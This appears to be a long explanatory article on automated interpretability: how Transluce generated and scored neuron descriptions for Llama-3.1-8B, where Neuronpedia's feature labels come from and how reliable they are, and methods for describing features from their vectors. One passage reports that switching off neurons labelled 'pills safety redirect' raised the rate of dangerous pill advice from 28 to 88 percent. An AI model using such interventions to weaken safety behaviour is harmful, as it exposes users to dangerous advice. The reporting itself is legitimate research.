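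The five scores average 0.25, so a pipeline that accepted the first attempt would probably have produced a useless description of this neuron. If one attempt in five produces a good description, the chance of at least one in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6 percent. Best-of-k therefore helps most with neurons that the explainer describes correctly some of the time. It works only if at least one candidate fits and the scorer gives the best one the highest score.

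*NeuronScope* criticises best-of-k because the explainer gets no feedback between attempts. In its method, the explainer sees earlier descriptions with their scores and tries to improve on them, writing eight new candidates in each of up to five rounds. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508. The baseline descriptions had no refinement, so some of the gain may come from trying up to 40 more candidates. A comparison with 40 independent attempts would show how much the feedback adds.

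### Training a small simulator

The simulator had to process about 573 million texts, because each of the 917,504 descriptions had 25 candidates and each candidate had 25 texts. Choi and colleagues found OpenAI's all-at-once prompt too slow for this, because the prompt is long and only a large model follows it well.

Transluce therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it further on this one task. Its input is a description followed by the plain text. At each token of the text, the simulator predicts the current token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token as a language model normally would. In one of Transluce's examples, the description is about due dates and deadlines, and the text is "Submissions are due September 1st", which has eight tokens. The simulator predicts all eight activations in one pass. It is faster than a prompted simulator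 because the model is smaller and needs no instructions, worked examples or placeholders.

Training a simulator requires descriptions paired with true activations. The descriptions should be accurate, since a simulator trained on bad ones may learn to give descriptions little weight. But Transluce needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate, so it trained two in succession.

1. **A simulator trained on unselected descriptions.** Transluce took 2,000 random neurons and another 109 with descriptions that mention the control tokens of the chat format. It paired each of their validation texts with a randomly chosen candidate description, which gave 105,450 training examples.
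2. **A simulator trained on selected descriptions.** Transluce used the earlier simulator to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons. It paired the best candidate for each polarity with 5 of the 25 texts, which gave about 20,000 examples, and trained the final simulator on these.

Some neurons respond to control tokens, the markers that open a text or end a turn in a chat, and a correct description has to mention them. The simulator uses the same markers, so at first it couldn't score such descriptions. Transluce solved this by adding four substitute tokens to the simulator's vocabulary.

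Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may also teach the simulator connections between descriptions and activations that people would not make. In an invented example, GPT-4o-mini often writes "technical terms" for neurons that are really active on punctuation in code. A simulator trained on enough of these cases could learn to predict activity on punctuation whenever it gets that description. The description would then score well even though it would lead a human reader to look for the wrong tokens.

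The fine-tuned simulator also generally gives higher scores. Transluce's descriptions of the same 100 neurons averaged 0.61 with this simulator but 0.38 with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a prompt like OpenAI's, a difference due entirely to the scorer. With both scorers, Transluce's descriptions scored slightly higher than a human annotator's.

### From GPT-4o-mini to an open explainer

Best-of-k generates and scores many candidates for each description it keeps. To reduce this waste, Transluce used distillation, training an explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions so that a single attempt would more often match their quality.

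| Explainer | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning | none from Transluce | 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 neurons |
| Distilled GPT-4o-mini | the best of those 50 | 25 candidates for each polarity of all 458,752 neurons |
| Distilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the best of those 25, for 8,000 neurons | open explainer |

As before, both distilled explainers receive 10 to 20 exemplars, but they get no worked example because they learned during training what a description should look like.

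Choi and colleagues measured how the average score of the best description rises with the number of candidates. The relationship follows a power law with an upper limit, which has the general form

score(k) ≈ L − a / kᵇ

where L is the limit and a and b are constants. With the invented values L = 0.65, a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, one candidate would give a score of 0.40, 4 would give 0.525, 25 would give 0.60 and 100 would give 0.625. Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. Transluce fitted its curve to the results for up to 25 candidates, and the curve correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50. A team with a fixed budget can therefore test a small sample of neurons and estimate in advance what further candidates would add.

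Distillation raised the score at every number of candidates. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning would need about 150 candidates to match the score that the distilled version reached with 50. The measurements stop at 50, so the 150 figure presumably comes from extending the fitted curve. The distilled version's curve also levels off at a higher score, so by this estimate, generating more candidates with the plain model would never fully make up for the lack of training.

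Switching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct brought another, much smaller gain. This 8B model could outscore the model that wrote its training data because it learned only from the best of 25 descriptions, so its usual output can be better than its teacher's. The scoring may also have been biased towards it. The simulator is a fine-tuned copy of the same Llama model and was trained on descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini. An explainer trained on descriptions that this simulator ranked highly has an advantage in any comparison that uses the simulator.

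**The distilled GPT-4o-mini generated the descriptions in the published database, not the open 8B model.** Choi and colleagues explain that GPU supply limited how fast they could run the Llama explainer, while only the API rate limit constrained GPT-4o-mini, which was more efficient for them. In the conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt, one of the project's researchers, describes the pipeline as consisting of open-weight 8B models. This is true of the tools that others can now use, but the database's descriptions came from a proprietary model. Transluce puts the cost at about five cents per neuron.

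*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports an outside test of the database that did not use Transluce's simulator. The test compared the published descriptions of 80 neurons from each layer with ones that GPT-4o-mini had written without best-of-k. For each description, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five.

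The published descriptions passed for 89.8 percent of neurons and the plain ones for 85.6 percent. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the test is easy. A meaningless description would pass about half the time, and an overly broad one will often pass too. The test therefore confirms that the selection favours better descriptions, but it can't confirm that they are as precise as their simulation scores imply.

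The scores in the database also vary by layer. OpenAI had found lower scores in the later layers of GPT-2 XL, but in Llama the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks, one high and one low. These layers seem to contain two groups of neurons, one that short phrases describe well and one that they describe poorly.

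### Why neurons and not features?

Choi and colleagues suggest that others may want to apply their method to SAE features. They chose neurons because neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train an SAE first, and because neuron descriptions had proved good enough for studying the model's behaviour.

Transluce adds that polysemantic neurons may be worth studying for their own sake. Its researchers found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated texts. If one neuron stores several concepts, they may interfere with each other, which could cause errors in the model's answers. An SAE aims to separate such concepts, so a researcher who looked only at features might miss the overlap.

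EleutherAI's detection scores indicate that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. Later work at Transluce compared how many of each it takes to account for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The parents". They kept a small set of units active as usual, fixed all others of the same kind at their average activation, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, about the same as with SAE features.

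Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the numbers in the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' own activations. Using the activations reduced the number of units by a factor of about 100, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are neurons "in disguise".

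These results don't contradict EleutherAI's. A model may rely on a small number of neurons for one task even if each neuron also responds to unrelated things elsewhere, which would make it hard to describe in a phrase. Neurons are a reasonable choice for finding which parts of a model produced a particular answer, but features are still better for building a catalogue of short, reliable descriptions.

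In the same study, Arora and colleagues used the descriptions to examine how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. One neuron was described as activating negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. When the researchers changed the activation of this neuron alone, the model's top answer switched from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. The description had helped them find a neuron that affects the answer, although they chose the 23 by hand, and these make up less than a tenth of the neurons in the circuit.

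### What people have used the descriptions for

Transluce produced the descriptions mainly for Monitor, its observability interface. In Monitor, a user can chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, search the neurons behind an answer by their descriptions, and strengthen or suppress groups of those neurons. Steinhardt reports using Monitor to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11.

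In a comment on Transluce's founding letter, a user describes a similar case. Llama answered that "berry" contains no letter r. Monitor showed a group of active neurons whose descriptions mentioned currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is one anecdote, and changing a neuron can correct an answer even if that neuron didn't cause the mistake. But without descriptions, the user would have had little idea which neurons to try.

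Transluce also learned from early use of Monitor that steering needs more precise descriptions than the simulation score rewards. To suppress a concept, a user has to know both when a neuron is active and in which related contexts it is inactive, but the score mostly tests the first.

A single answer can involve too many neurons for a person to practically read each description, so Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions. GPT-4o-mini first condenses the descriptions, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026). An embedding model then converts them into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors by similarity, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group. No step tests these titles against the neurons' activations, so they are less reliable than the descriptions.

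Dasdan and colleagues used the interface to study how Llama processes 54 moral questions. About 5 percent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on the list, compared with ninth for the other questions. The researchers note that a high rank doesn't show that a neuron influenced the model's verdict. They also didn't check the descriptions on their prompts, so an error in the database would carry over into their counts.

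### What Transluce has released

Transluce offers the 8B explainer and simulator for download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neither has changed since 31 October 2024. Transluce's code repository, observatory, was created the same day, according to Ecosyste.ms, and contains the description pipeline and Monitor under the permissive MIT licence. The setup instructions in its November 2024 version still included adding access keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models. Transluce's GitHub page lists an update to the repository in March 2026.

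*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 explainer and simulator to groups of neurons within a circuit. Its exemplars mark the tokens that contributed most to a group's activation, which may come well before the token on which the neurons are active. Like ordinary activations, these contributions are recorded as one number per token, so the two models could process them without further training.

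One experiment used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. The prompt worked in 28 percent of attempts without intervention, and in 88 percent when the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons that the pipeline had labelled "pills safety redirect". The increase fits the label, although about a fifth of the answers with the neurons off were incoherent.

Transluce published newer explainers for features of Llama models, and another simulator, in December 2025 and January 2026. These releases appear to belong to a separate project on training language models to explain their own computations.

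## Where do Neuronpedia's labels come from?

Transluce used a single procedure to describe the neurons of one model. Neuronpedia, a public website and database, collects descriptions for dozens of models, and these come from many explainers, prompts and contributors. A label's reliability therefore depends on its origin.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. It soon became a game, as Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). Players wrote more than 10,000 descriptions of neurons, which language models scored, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and began building tools for researchers.

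Neuronpedia and SAELens, a library for training SAEs, both belong to Decode Research, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, among its supporters.

Lin opened the site's code and data on 31 March 2025. The database then held 11 models, over 60 million features and similar units, and over 50 million labels. The home page now lists 40 models but gives no total for labels. The collection has at least doubled if all 64 million features that Chanin and colleagues announced for Google's Gemma 3 models are online. Neurons have also returned to the site. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million of them on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.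 Even if each explanation covers a different neuron, about 85 percent of the neurons have none.

### How a label gets onto the site

Neuronpedia's 50 million labels are too many to write by hand, so nearly all of them must come from automatic runs. A typical feature page shows the label, the explainer method, the language model that wrote the label and sometimes the account that requested it. For one feature in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, the page lists the method as "oai_token-act-pair", the model as GPT-4o-mini and the account as "@bot".

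Neuronpedia sometimes repeats these runs with a newer method. In November 2025, it announced new labels for many of the Gemma Scope features, including those in five layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Labels in neighbouring layers of the same model may therefore come from different explainers. If a researcher found that labels become more specific from one layer to the next, the cause could be the explainer rather than the model.

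Other labels come from outside contributors. EleutherAI provided descriptions for SAEs of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* credits the explanations of its MLP neurons to community researchers. Many groups upload only the SAE, and Neuronpedia then runs an explainer on it.

Users can request new labels too, by choosing a method and a model on a feature's page, though Lin's instructions from April 2025 imply that they need their own key for OpenAI's models. On one page, Neuronpedia credits the request to a named user, who chose an EleutherAI method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an older part of the documentation, users can also write their own explanations and vote on existing ones.

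A feature can have several labels that don't quite agree. For one GPT-2 Small feature, Neuronpedia shows a label by GPT-3.5-Turbo about "achieving a high score" and another by GPT-4o-mini about the word "scored", especially in sports. Testing the feature on a sentence about a student who scored badly in an exam would help to decide between them, because the sentence contains the word "scored" but doesn't describe a high score.

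### What the explainer receives

The methods differ mainly in whether the explainer receives only the texts that activate a feature or also the tokens that the feature promotes. When a feature is active, the model adds a multiple of the feature's dictionary vector to the residual stream, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest numbers. Neuronpedia lists these tokens as "positive logits". A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The calculation needs no text, but it leaves out anything that later layers do with the feature.

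Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's 2023 prompt, adapted for newer explainers. Neuronpedia has used it with models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* adds the promoted tokens to this prompt and asks for shorter answers.

In June 2025, Lin introduced a different method, *np_max-act-logits*, in an attempt to reproduce one that Anthropic had used. It gives the explainer 24 tokens around each activation peak, the most strongly activating token, the tokens that come immediately after the peaks, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most.

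Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains the change with three examples from transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The old method described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one identified the promoted tokens as city names. The old method labelled another feature "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The token after the peak activation was always "8", so the new label was "say 8". The list of promoted tokens didn't help with this feature, and the new method worked only because it also lists the tokens that follow the peak. The new method also shortened a third label from 23 words to "sounds".

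Features like "say 8" are a serious problem for a method that concentrates on the active token, because that token can be different in every exemplar, while what the exemplars share comes one position later. Lin acknowledges that the new method, which relies on lists of single tokens, may miss a subtle pattern that extends over a longer text. Lin had not found an example of this, but the new method did better in all three published comparisons, so they don't show how often it does worse.

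A later version, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, uses the same kinds of information but gives the explainer fewer instructions. Neuronpedia recommends it for Gemini 2.0 Flash or better. Much of the published output comes from a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and some of it is poor. The label of one Gemma 3 27B feature is several hundred words of unfinished reasoning, in which the explainer copies out the lists, tries various patterns and stops at "Let's reconsider". Another label is a list of words beginning with "Shak", including "Shakshuka" and "Shakira", and a third is the single letter "M".

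Readers can notice these failures, but a neat label such as "legal representation" could be wrong without any obvious sign. The choice of explainer also affects the label, even when the method stays the same. For one feature of Gemma 2 2B, using *np_max-act-logits*, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "con" and GPT-4.1 nano produced "science/tech". The excerpt beside both labels is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini's label apparently describes the letters and GPT's the subject, and a single excerpt isn't enough to tell which is right.

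### How many labels have a score?

Neuronpedia has not published the share of its labels that have been scored. According to its older documentation, "some explanations are also scored" by GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, on a scale up to 100. Feature pages for Pythia-70M and Gemma 3 27B show "No Scores" under an automatic label. The share may well be small, because *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) notes that scoring a label costs even more than writing it.

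Users can request a score. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* is EleutherAI's fuzzing test, with the same leniency towards broad descriptions.

Lin and Chanin added three experimental scores for labels in May 2026. All three use a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation vector into text and the other turns text back into a vector. One score converts the label into a vector and compares it with the feature's vector, which Lin and Chanin found works poorly. For the other two, the autoencoder describes the feature, and the score measures how similar that description is to the label. These work somewhat better, but they don't test the label against the feature's activations, so a label gets a high score if both the model that wrote it and the autoencoder make the same mistake.

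### Reading one feature page

Feature 1381 in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B comes from *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Its SAE has about 32,000 features. An archived copy of the feature's page on Neuronpedia contains these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses" |
| Positive logits | Ten tokens: three forms of "description" (0.35 to 0.47, one of them without a space before it), the singular and plural of "account" (0.41 and 0.34), and "analysis" (0.41), "discussion" (0.36), "consideration" (0.35), "examination" (0.33) and "view" (0.32) |
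| Negative logits | Numbers and word fragments such as "926", "arro" and "zin" (−0.15 to −0.13) |
| Activation density | 0.312% |
| Activating texts | "No Known Activations" |

The label has at least three possible meanings. The feature could be active throughout passages that describe something in detail, on nouns such as "description" and "analysis", or on the words before such a noun, such as "detailed" in "a detailed description".

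The promoted tokens make the last reading the most plausible. They are all nouns for a way of presenting or considering something, and nine of the ten begin with a space, which means those nine start new words. A feature that raises the probability of "description" is most useful just before that word, because the word after it would more often be "of". The label contains "detailed", which is not among the promoted tokens, so the explainer presumably took it from the exemplars. If this reading is right, "say description or analysis" would be a more accurate label than the published one.

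The negative logits add little information about the feature. Their tokens are numbers and fragments with no obvious connection, and the logits are much closer to zero than those of the promoted tokens. The feature seems to promote one group of words without suppressing another.

At this density, the feature is active on about 3 tokens in 1,000. Neuronpedia calculated the layer 17 feature's data from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or 3.1 million tokens. In a sample of that size, feature 1381 would be active on about 9,800 tokens, and the peak tokens of twenty exemplars would be only about 0.2 percent of these. The explainer may have described the strongest cases correctly and still missed what most of the others have in common.

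A feature with this density must have activating texts, so "No Known Activations" is probably a fault of the archived copy. Copies of other feature pages contain the same line. Without the texts, a reader can't tell which of the three meanings applies. The copy also lists no explainer, method or score. Labels from the same SAE collection, such as the one in layer 17, came from GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's prompt, so this one may have the same origin.

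The label's origin affects how strongly its agreement with the promoted tokens supports it. OpenAI's prompt doesn't include those tokens, so if GPT-4o-mini wrote the label with that prompt, the agreement is independent evidence that the label is at least roughly right. If the explainer was given the promoted tokens, the agreement would be very weak evidence, because the explainer could have copied the theme from the list.

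Disagreement is also hard to interpret. A feature in the first layer of Pythia-70M has the label "the action of understanding or explaining meanings", but it mostly promotes symbols such as "°", "£" and "©". The label may be wrong, but a first-layer feature can act mainly through later layers, and the list of promoted tokens doesn't capture that. The list is better evidence for a feature in layer 23 of 32, where fewer layers remain.

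On a working page, a reader can look through the activating texts and, for many SAEs, enter new ones. For feature 1381, three sentences would be a good start:

- "She gave a detailed description of the house" shows whether the peak is on "detailed" or on "description".
- "The house has three bedrooms, a slate roof and a walled garden" shows whether the feature responds to an actual description that doesn't contain the word.
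- "She opened a savings account at the bank" shows whether it responds before "account" in an unrelated sense.

This test isn't available everywhere. Neuronpedia's page for a set of EleutherAI's SAEs, *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, has a notice that users must ask the team to enable it. Where the test is available, a few sentences can prove a label wrong, but measuring how often the label is right would take a large random sample of the feature's activations, including weak ones.

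### How people use the labels

Search depends on the labels most directly. Users can search 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels. They can also search by inference, which runs a text through the model and returns the features most active on it. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a version that lists the top features for each token. Search by inference doesn't use labels to find features, but users still rely on them to make sense of the results.

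A wrong label makes a feature appear in label searches where it doesn't belong and keeps it out of those where it does. Users can notice the first error by opening the feature's page, but they have no way to notice the second. Someone who searches for features about the number 8 and finds none might conclude that the SAE has no such feature, when it has one labeled "citation numbers".

People also use labels to choose which features to strengthen or suppress when steering a model. Steering can expose a bad label, because strengthening a feature labeled "cats" is unlikely to make the model talk about cats if the feature has nothing to do with them. But a failed attempt doesn't prove the label wrong, because a feature that is active on a topic doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it.

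Circuit graphs offer less protection. They show which features contributed to a model's answer and how those features influenced one another. Anthropic released the code for producing them in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, and Neuronpedia hosts the interface. Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs within weeks. When a user points at a feature, its label appears by default, and the labels for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B came from the new method.

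Suppose a user makes a graph for "3 + 5 =" and the feature that promotes "8" still has its old label, "citation numbers". The user may assume the feature is noise, remove it from the graph and look elsewhere for the source of the answer. The user's account would then be wrong even though the graph's numbers were correct. The chance of an error grows with the number of labels an account depends on. If each label is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten labels in a ten-feature account will be right only about 35 percent of the time.

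Neuronpedia offers its labels for bulk download, and users can save them with a graph. This makes research easier to repeat, but a downloaded copy keeps the old labels after the site replaces them. Two researchers studying the same feature may therefore have different descriptions of it, and may not know why unless they recorded the date, method and explainer.

Researchers have also trained models on labels to describe features directly from their vectors. Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage because they have no pattern for the model to learn, but systematic mistakes are worse. If the labels regularly describe the active token when the next one matters, the model will learn to do the same. A test that compares its output with other labels from the same source would count these mistakes as correct.

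### How independent are the open projects?

Anyone can inspect Neuronpedia's code, download its data or run their own copy of the site, but companies made most of what it contains. Of the 40 models on its home page, 37 come from Google, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The other three are EleutherAI's Pythia and two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Many of the SAEs also come from companies. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope collections, Alibaba released Qwen Scope, and the start-up Goodfire supplied an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The alternatives to company work are stronger here, since OpenMOSS, EleutherAI and individual researchers have contributed their own SAEs. People outside the companies can train SAEs for any model with downloadable weights, but they rarely have the computing power to train large collections for every layer.

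The explainers are the easiest part to replace. Most of the labels on the method pages come from GPT, Gemini or Claude models, and Transluce used GPT-4o-mini for its published database. People who run their own copy of the site also need an OpenAI key to search the labels, according to instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI's pipeline shows that Llama can write the descriptions instead, although EleutherAI found Llama's somewhat worse than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama is a company's model too, but Meta can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

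Once a company retires a proprietary explainer, nobody outside the company can reproduce its labels or check whether a surprising one arose by chance. With a downloaded model, researchers can rerun the same prompt years later. They can also describe private data without sending it to a company.

Gemini often describes Gemma's features on Neuronpedia, which may create a conflict of interest because Google makes both models. Nothing in the published labels suggests that Gemini makes Gemma look safer than it is. A more likely problem is that the two models share blind spots because they learned from similar data. Researchers can test for both problems by having an unrelated model describe the same features and comparing the two sets of labels on new texts.

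They can do this only because Gemma's weights are public. Neuronpedia also displays graphs from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public. Readers can explore those graphs, but they can't check the labels by running new texts through the model.

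## Can a model describe a feature from its vector alone?

The explainers in the pipelines described so far work from texts that activate a neuron or feature. A newer method uses only the feature's vector. Researchers insert it into a language model's input in place of a word and ask the model what the word means.

This works because words and features have the same form inside a model. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The dictionary vector of a residual-stream feature, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls its decoder direction, has the same length, so it can be used in place of an embedding.

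SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, introduced the technique of having a model describe its own activations. *Self-explaining SAE features* then applied it to features. Its prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X", with the feature's vector in place of X, and begins the answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is", so that the model only has to complete the definition. The technique requires no training and no large proprietary explainer, and the description comes from the feature's vector rather than from the few texts on which the feature is most active.

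The vector's direction identifies the feature, but its length is arbitrary, so the researchers have to choose a scale to multiply it by. This is difficult because the right scale differs between features, and for most features only a narrow range works. Outside that range, the model still writes a fluent definition, but it doesn't describe the feature.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on code for handling events, such as a mouse click. At a scale of 1, the model defined it as "a small hill or mound of earth". At 2, the definition was "a device or system that detects and reports a specific event", which is at least close, and at 3 it was "a formal meeting or gathering". A reader who saw only one of these definitions couldn't tell whether it was right.

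Pepper and colleagues also tried six scales on each of 3,243 features. They counted a description as working if at least one of ten texts written from it activated the feature, which is a lenient standard. For about half of the features, none of the six descriptions worked, and all six worked for only about 9 percent.

### Training an explainer on Neuronpedia's labels

Li, Guo and colleagues at Transluce and MIT (2026) fine-tuned the explainer to handle such vectors instead of searching for the right scale. They published *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

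The subject model is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, without chat training. Each training example inserts a feature's vector into a question such as "What does this mean at layer 9?" and uses the feature's automatic label from Neuronpedia as the correct answer. The features come from the larger Llama Scope SAEs, which have about 131,000 features per layer. Li and colleagues held out 50 features from each of 31 layers and tested the explainers on these 1,550 features.

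The table gives two scores, both multiplied by 100. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each description was to the feature's published label, from 0 to 1. In 100 comparisons between two descriptions, this judge and a human annotator agreed 64 times and preferred opposite descriptions 3 times. The second is a simulation score from a small fine-tuned simulator like Transluce's earlier one. The last column gives the simulation score on whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. A whole activation is the complete residual-stream vector for one token of a web page.

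| Source of the description | Judge | Simulator | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
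| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Published labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature with the most similar vector and copies its label. An explainer that had only memorised its training data could do about as well as this method. The trained models do better, so they must have learned something more general.

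The judge scores a description by its agreement with the published label, even if that label is wrong, while the simulator tests the description against activations. Copying a neighbour's label scores much higher than SelfIE with the judge but lower with the simulator. Evidently, part of what an explainer learns from Neuronpedia's labels is their style.

With the simulator, the trained 8B model scores slightly higher than the labels it learned from, 45.1 against 43.3. The lead is small, and the simulator may bias the comparison in two ways. It was trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to typical phrases than to unusual ones. It also predicts how strongly the residual stream points in the feature's direction, which is rarely exactly zero, while the labels describe the SAE's own activations, which are zero on nearly every token. The labels might score higher if the test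 used SAE activations.

The method needs few labels. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the training data, the 8B model scored about 54 points on the judge measure and 36 on simulation, which were 71 and 80 percent of its final scores. Nearest neighbour needed all of the data to reach 58.5 and 33.7. With the same sample, Qwen3-8B reached only 35 and 24 percent of its own final scores.

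A team could therefore label about 32,000 features with an ordinary pipeline and have the trained explainer describe the remaining 4 million, but the descriptions would be worse than with full training. The resulting simulator score of 36 points is no better than SelfIE's score without any training, at least when the researchers kept the best of SelfIE's five attempts.

### Errors in the labels

Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They attributed 43.5 percent of these scores to a vague or incorrect Neuronpedia label and 11 percent to a mistake by the judge. Another 18 percent involved features active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which left too few examples to characterise them. The explainer was clearly at fault in only about 27 percent.

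One feature in layer 9 activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its published label describes technical terms "related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained explainer, which had only the vector, described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The judge counted this description as a complete failure because it didn't match the label.

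The 43.5 percent figure covers only the worst disagreements, so it is not an error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole. The average judge score was 76, so at most about 24 percent of the descriptions can have scored 0, and the bad labels found this way would make up at most about 10 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, because this method misses any systematic mistakes the explainer learned from the labels.

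Pepper and colleagues tested the labels more directly with generation scoring. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote very short conversations from each Llama Scope label, and only 36.6 percent of the conversations activated the labeled feature. For about a third of the features, none of the conversations did.

These figures probably make the labels look somewhat worse than they are. A feature that responds to long legal documents may never be active in a two-line chat, even if its label is accurate. Some failures will also be due to the model that wrote the conversations. Still, text that fits one of these labels usually doesn't activate the feature, which matters to people who search Neuronpedia for features to steer with.

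### An adapter with 4,097 parameters

Fine-tuning changes the explainer, so a fine-tuned model is no longer quite the same model as the one under study. Pepper and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, leave the language model exactly as it is. They train only a small adapter, which changes the vector before it enters the model:

f(v) = αv + b

Here v is the feature's vector, α is a number that scales it, and b is a fixed vector, called the bias, that the adapter adds to every scaled vector. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, b has 4,096 numbers, so the adapter has 4,097 parameters including α. With the made-up values α = 2 and b = (0.1, 0.3), the adapter would turn the vector (0.6, −0.8) into (1.3, −1.3).

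Training adjusts the scale α and the bias b so that the frozen model, given a feature's adapted vector, assigns a higher probability to the feature's published label. The loss falls as that probability rises. On held-out Llama Scope features, the loss was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with a trained scale alone and 1.79 with both scale and bias.

The greatest gain comes from a bias vector that is the same for every feature. To find out what the bias does, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. At a low scale, where the bias dominates, every description came out in capitals, and at the highest scale only 1.4 percent did. The descriptions were about as accurate as those from an ordinary adapter. Given only the bias and no feature, the Llama Scope adapter produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which sounds like a label but describes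 nothing in particular.

The bias therefore makes the model write in the form of a feature label, and the feature's vector determines the content. The loss makes the bias look more important than it is, because much of a label's predictability comes from its standard phrasing.

A medium-sized adapter with about 528,000 parameters did best on new features, with a loss of 1.62. A larger one with a full matrix of 16.8 million parameters reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features but 1.74 on new ones, because it had memorised individual labels.

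The next table compares the adapters with the automatic labels on Llama Scope features. The hit rate is the share of texts, written from the description, that activate the feature. Coverage is the share of features that at least one such text activates. Detection F1 comes from EleutherAI's Delphi library.

| Source of the description | Hit rate | Coverage | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 36.6% | 65.5% | 0.722 |
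| Labels plus five paraphrases | 41.1% | 67.8% | 0.712 |
| SelfIE without training | 30.1% | 48.8% | 0.577 |
| Adapter, 4,097 parameters | 46.1% | 67.8% | 0.706 |
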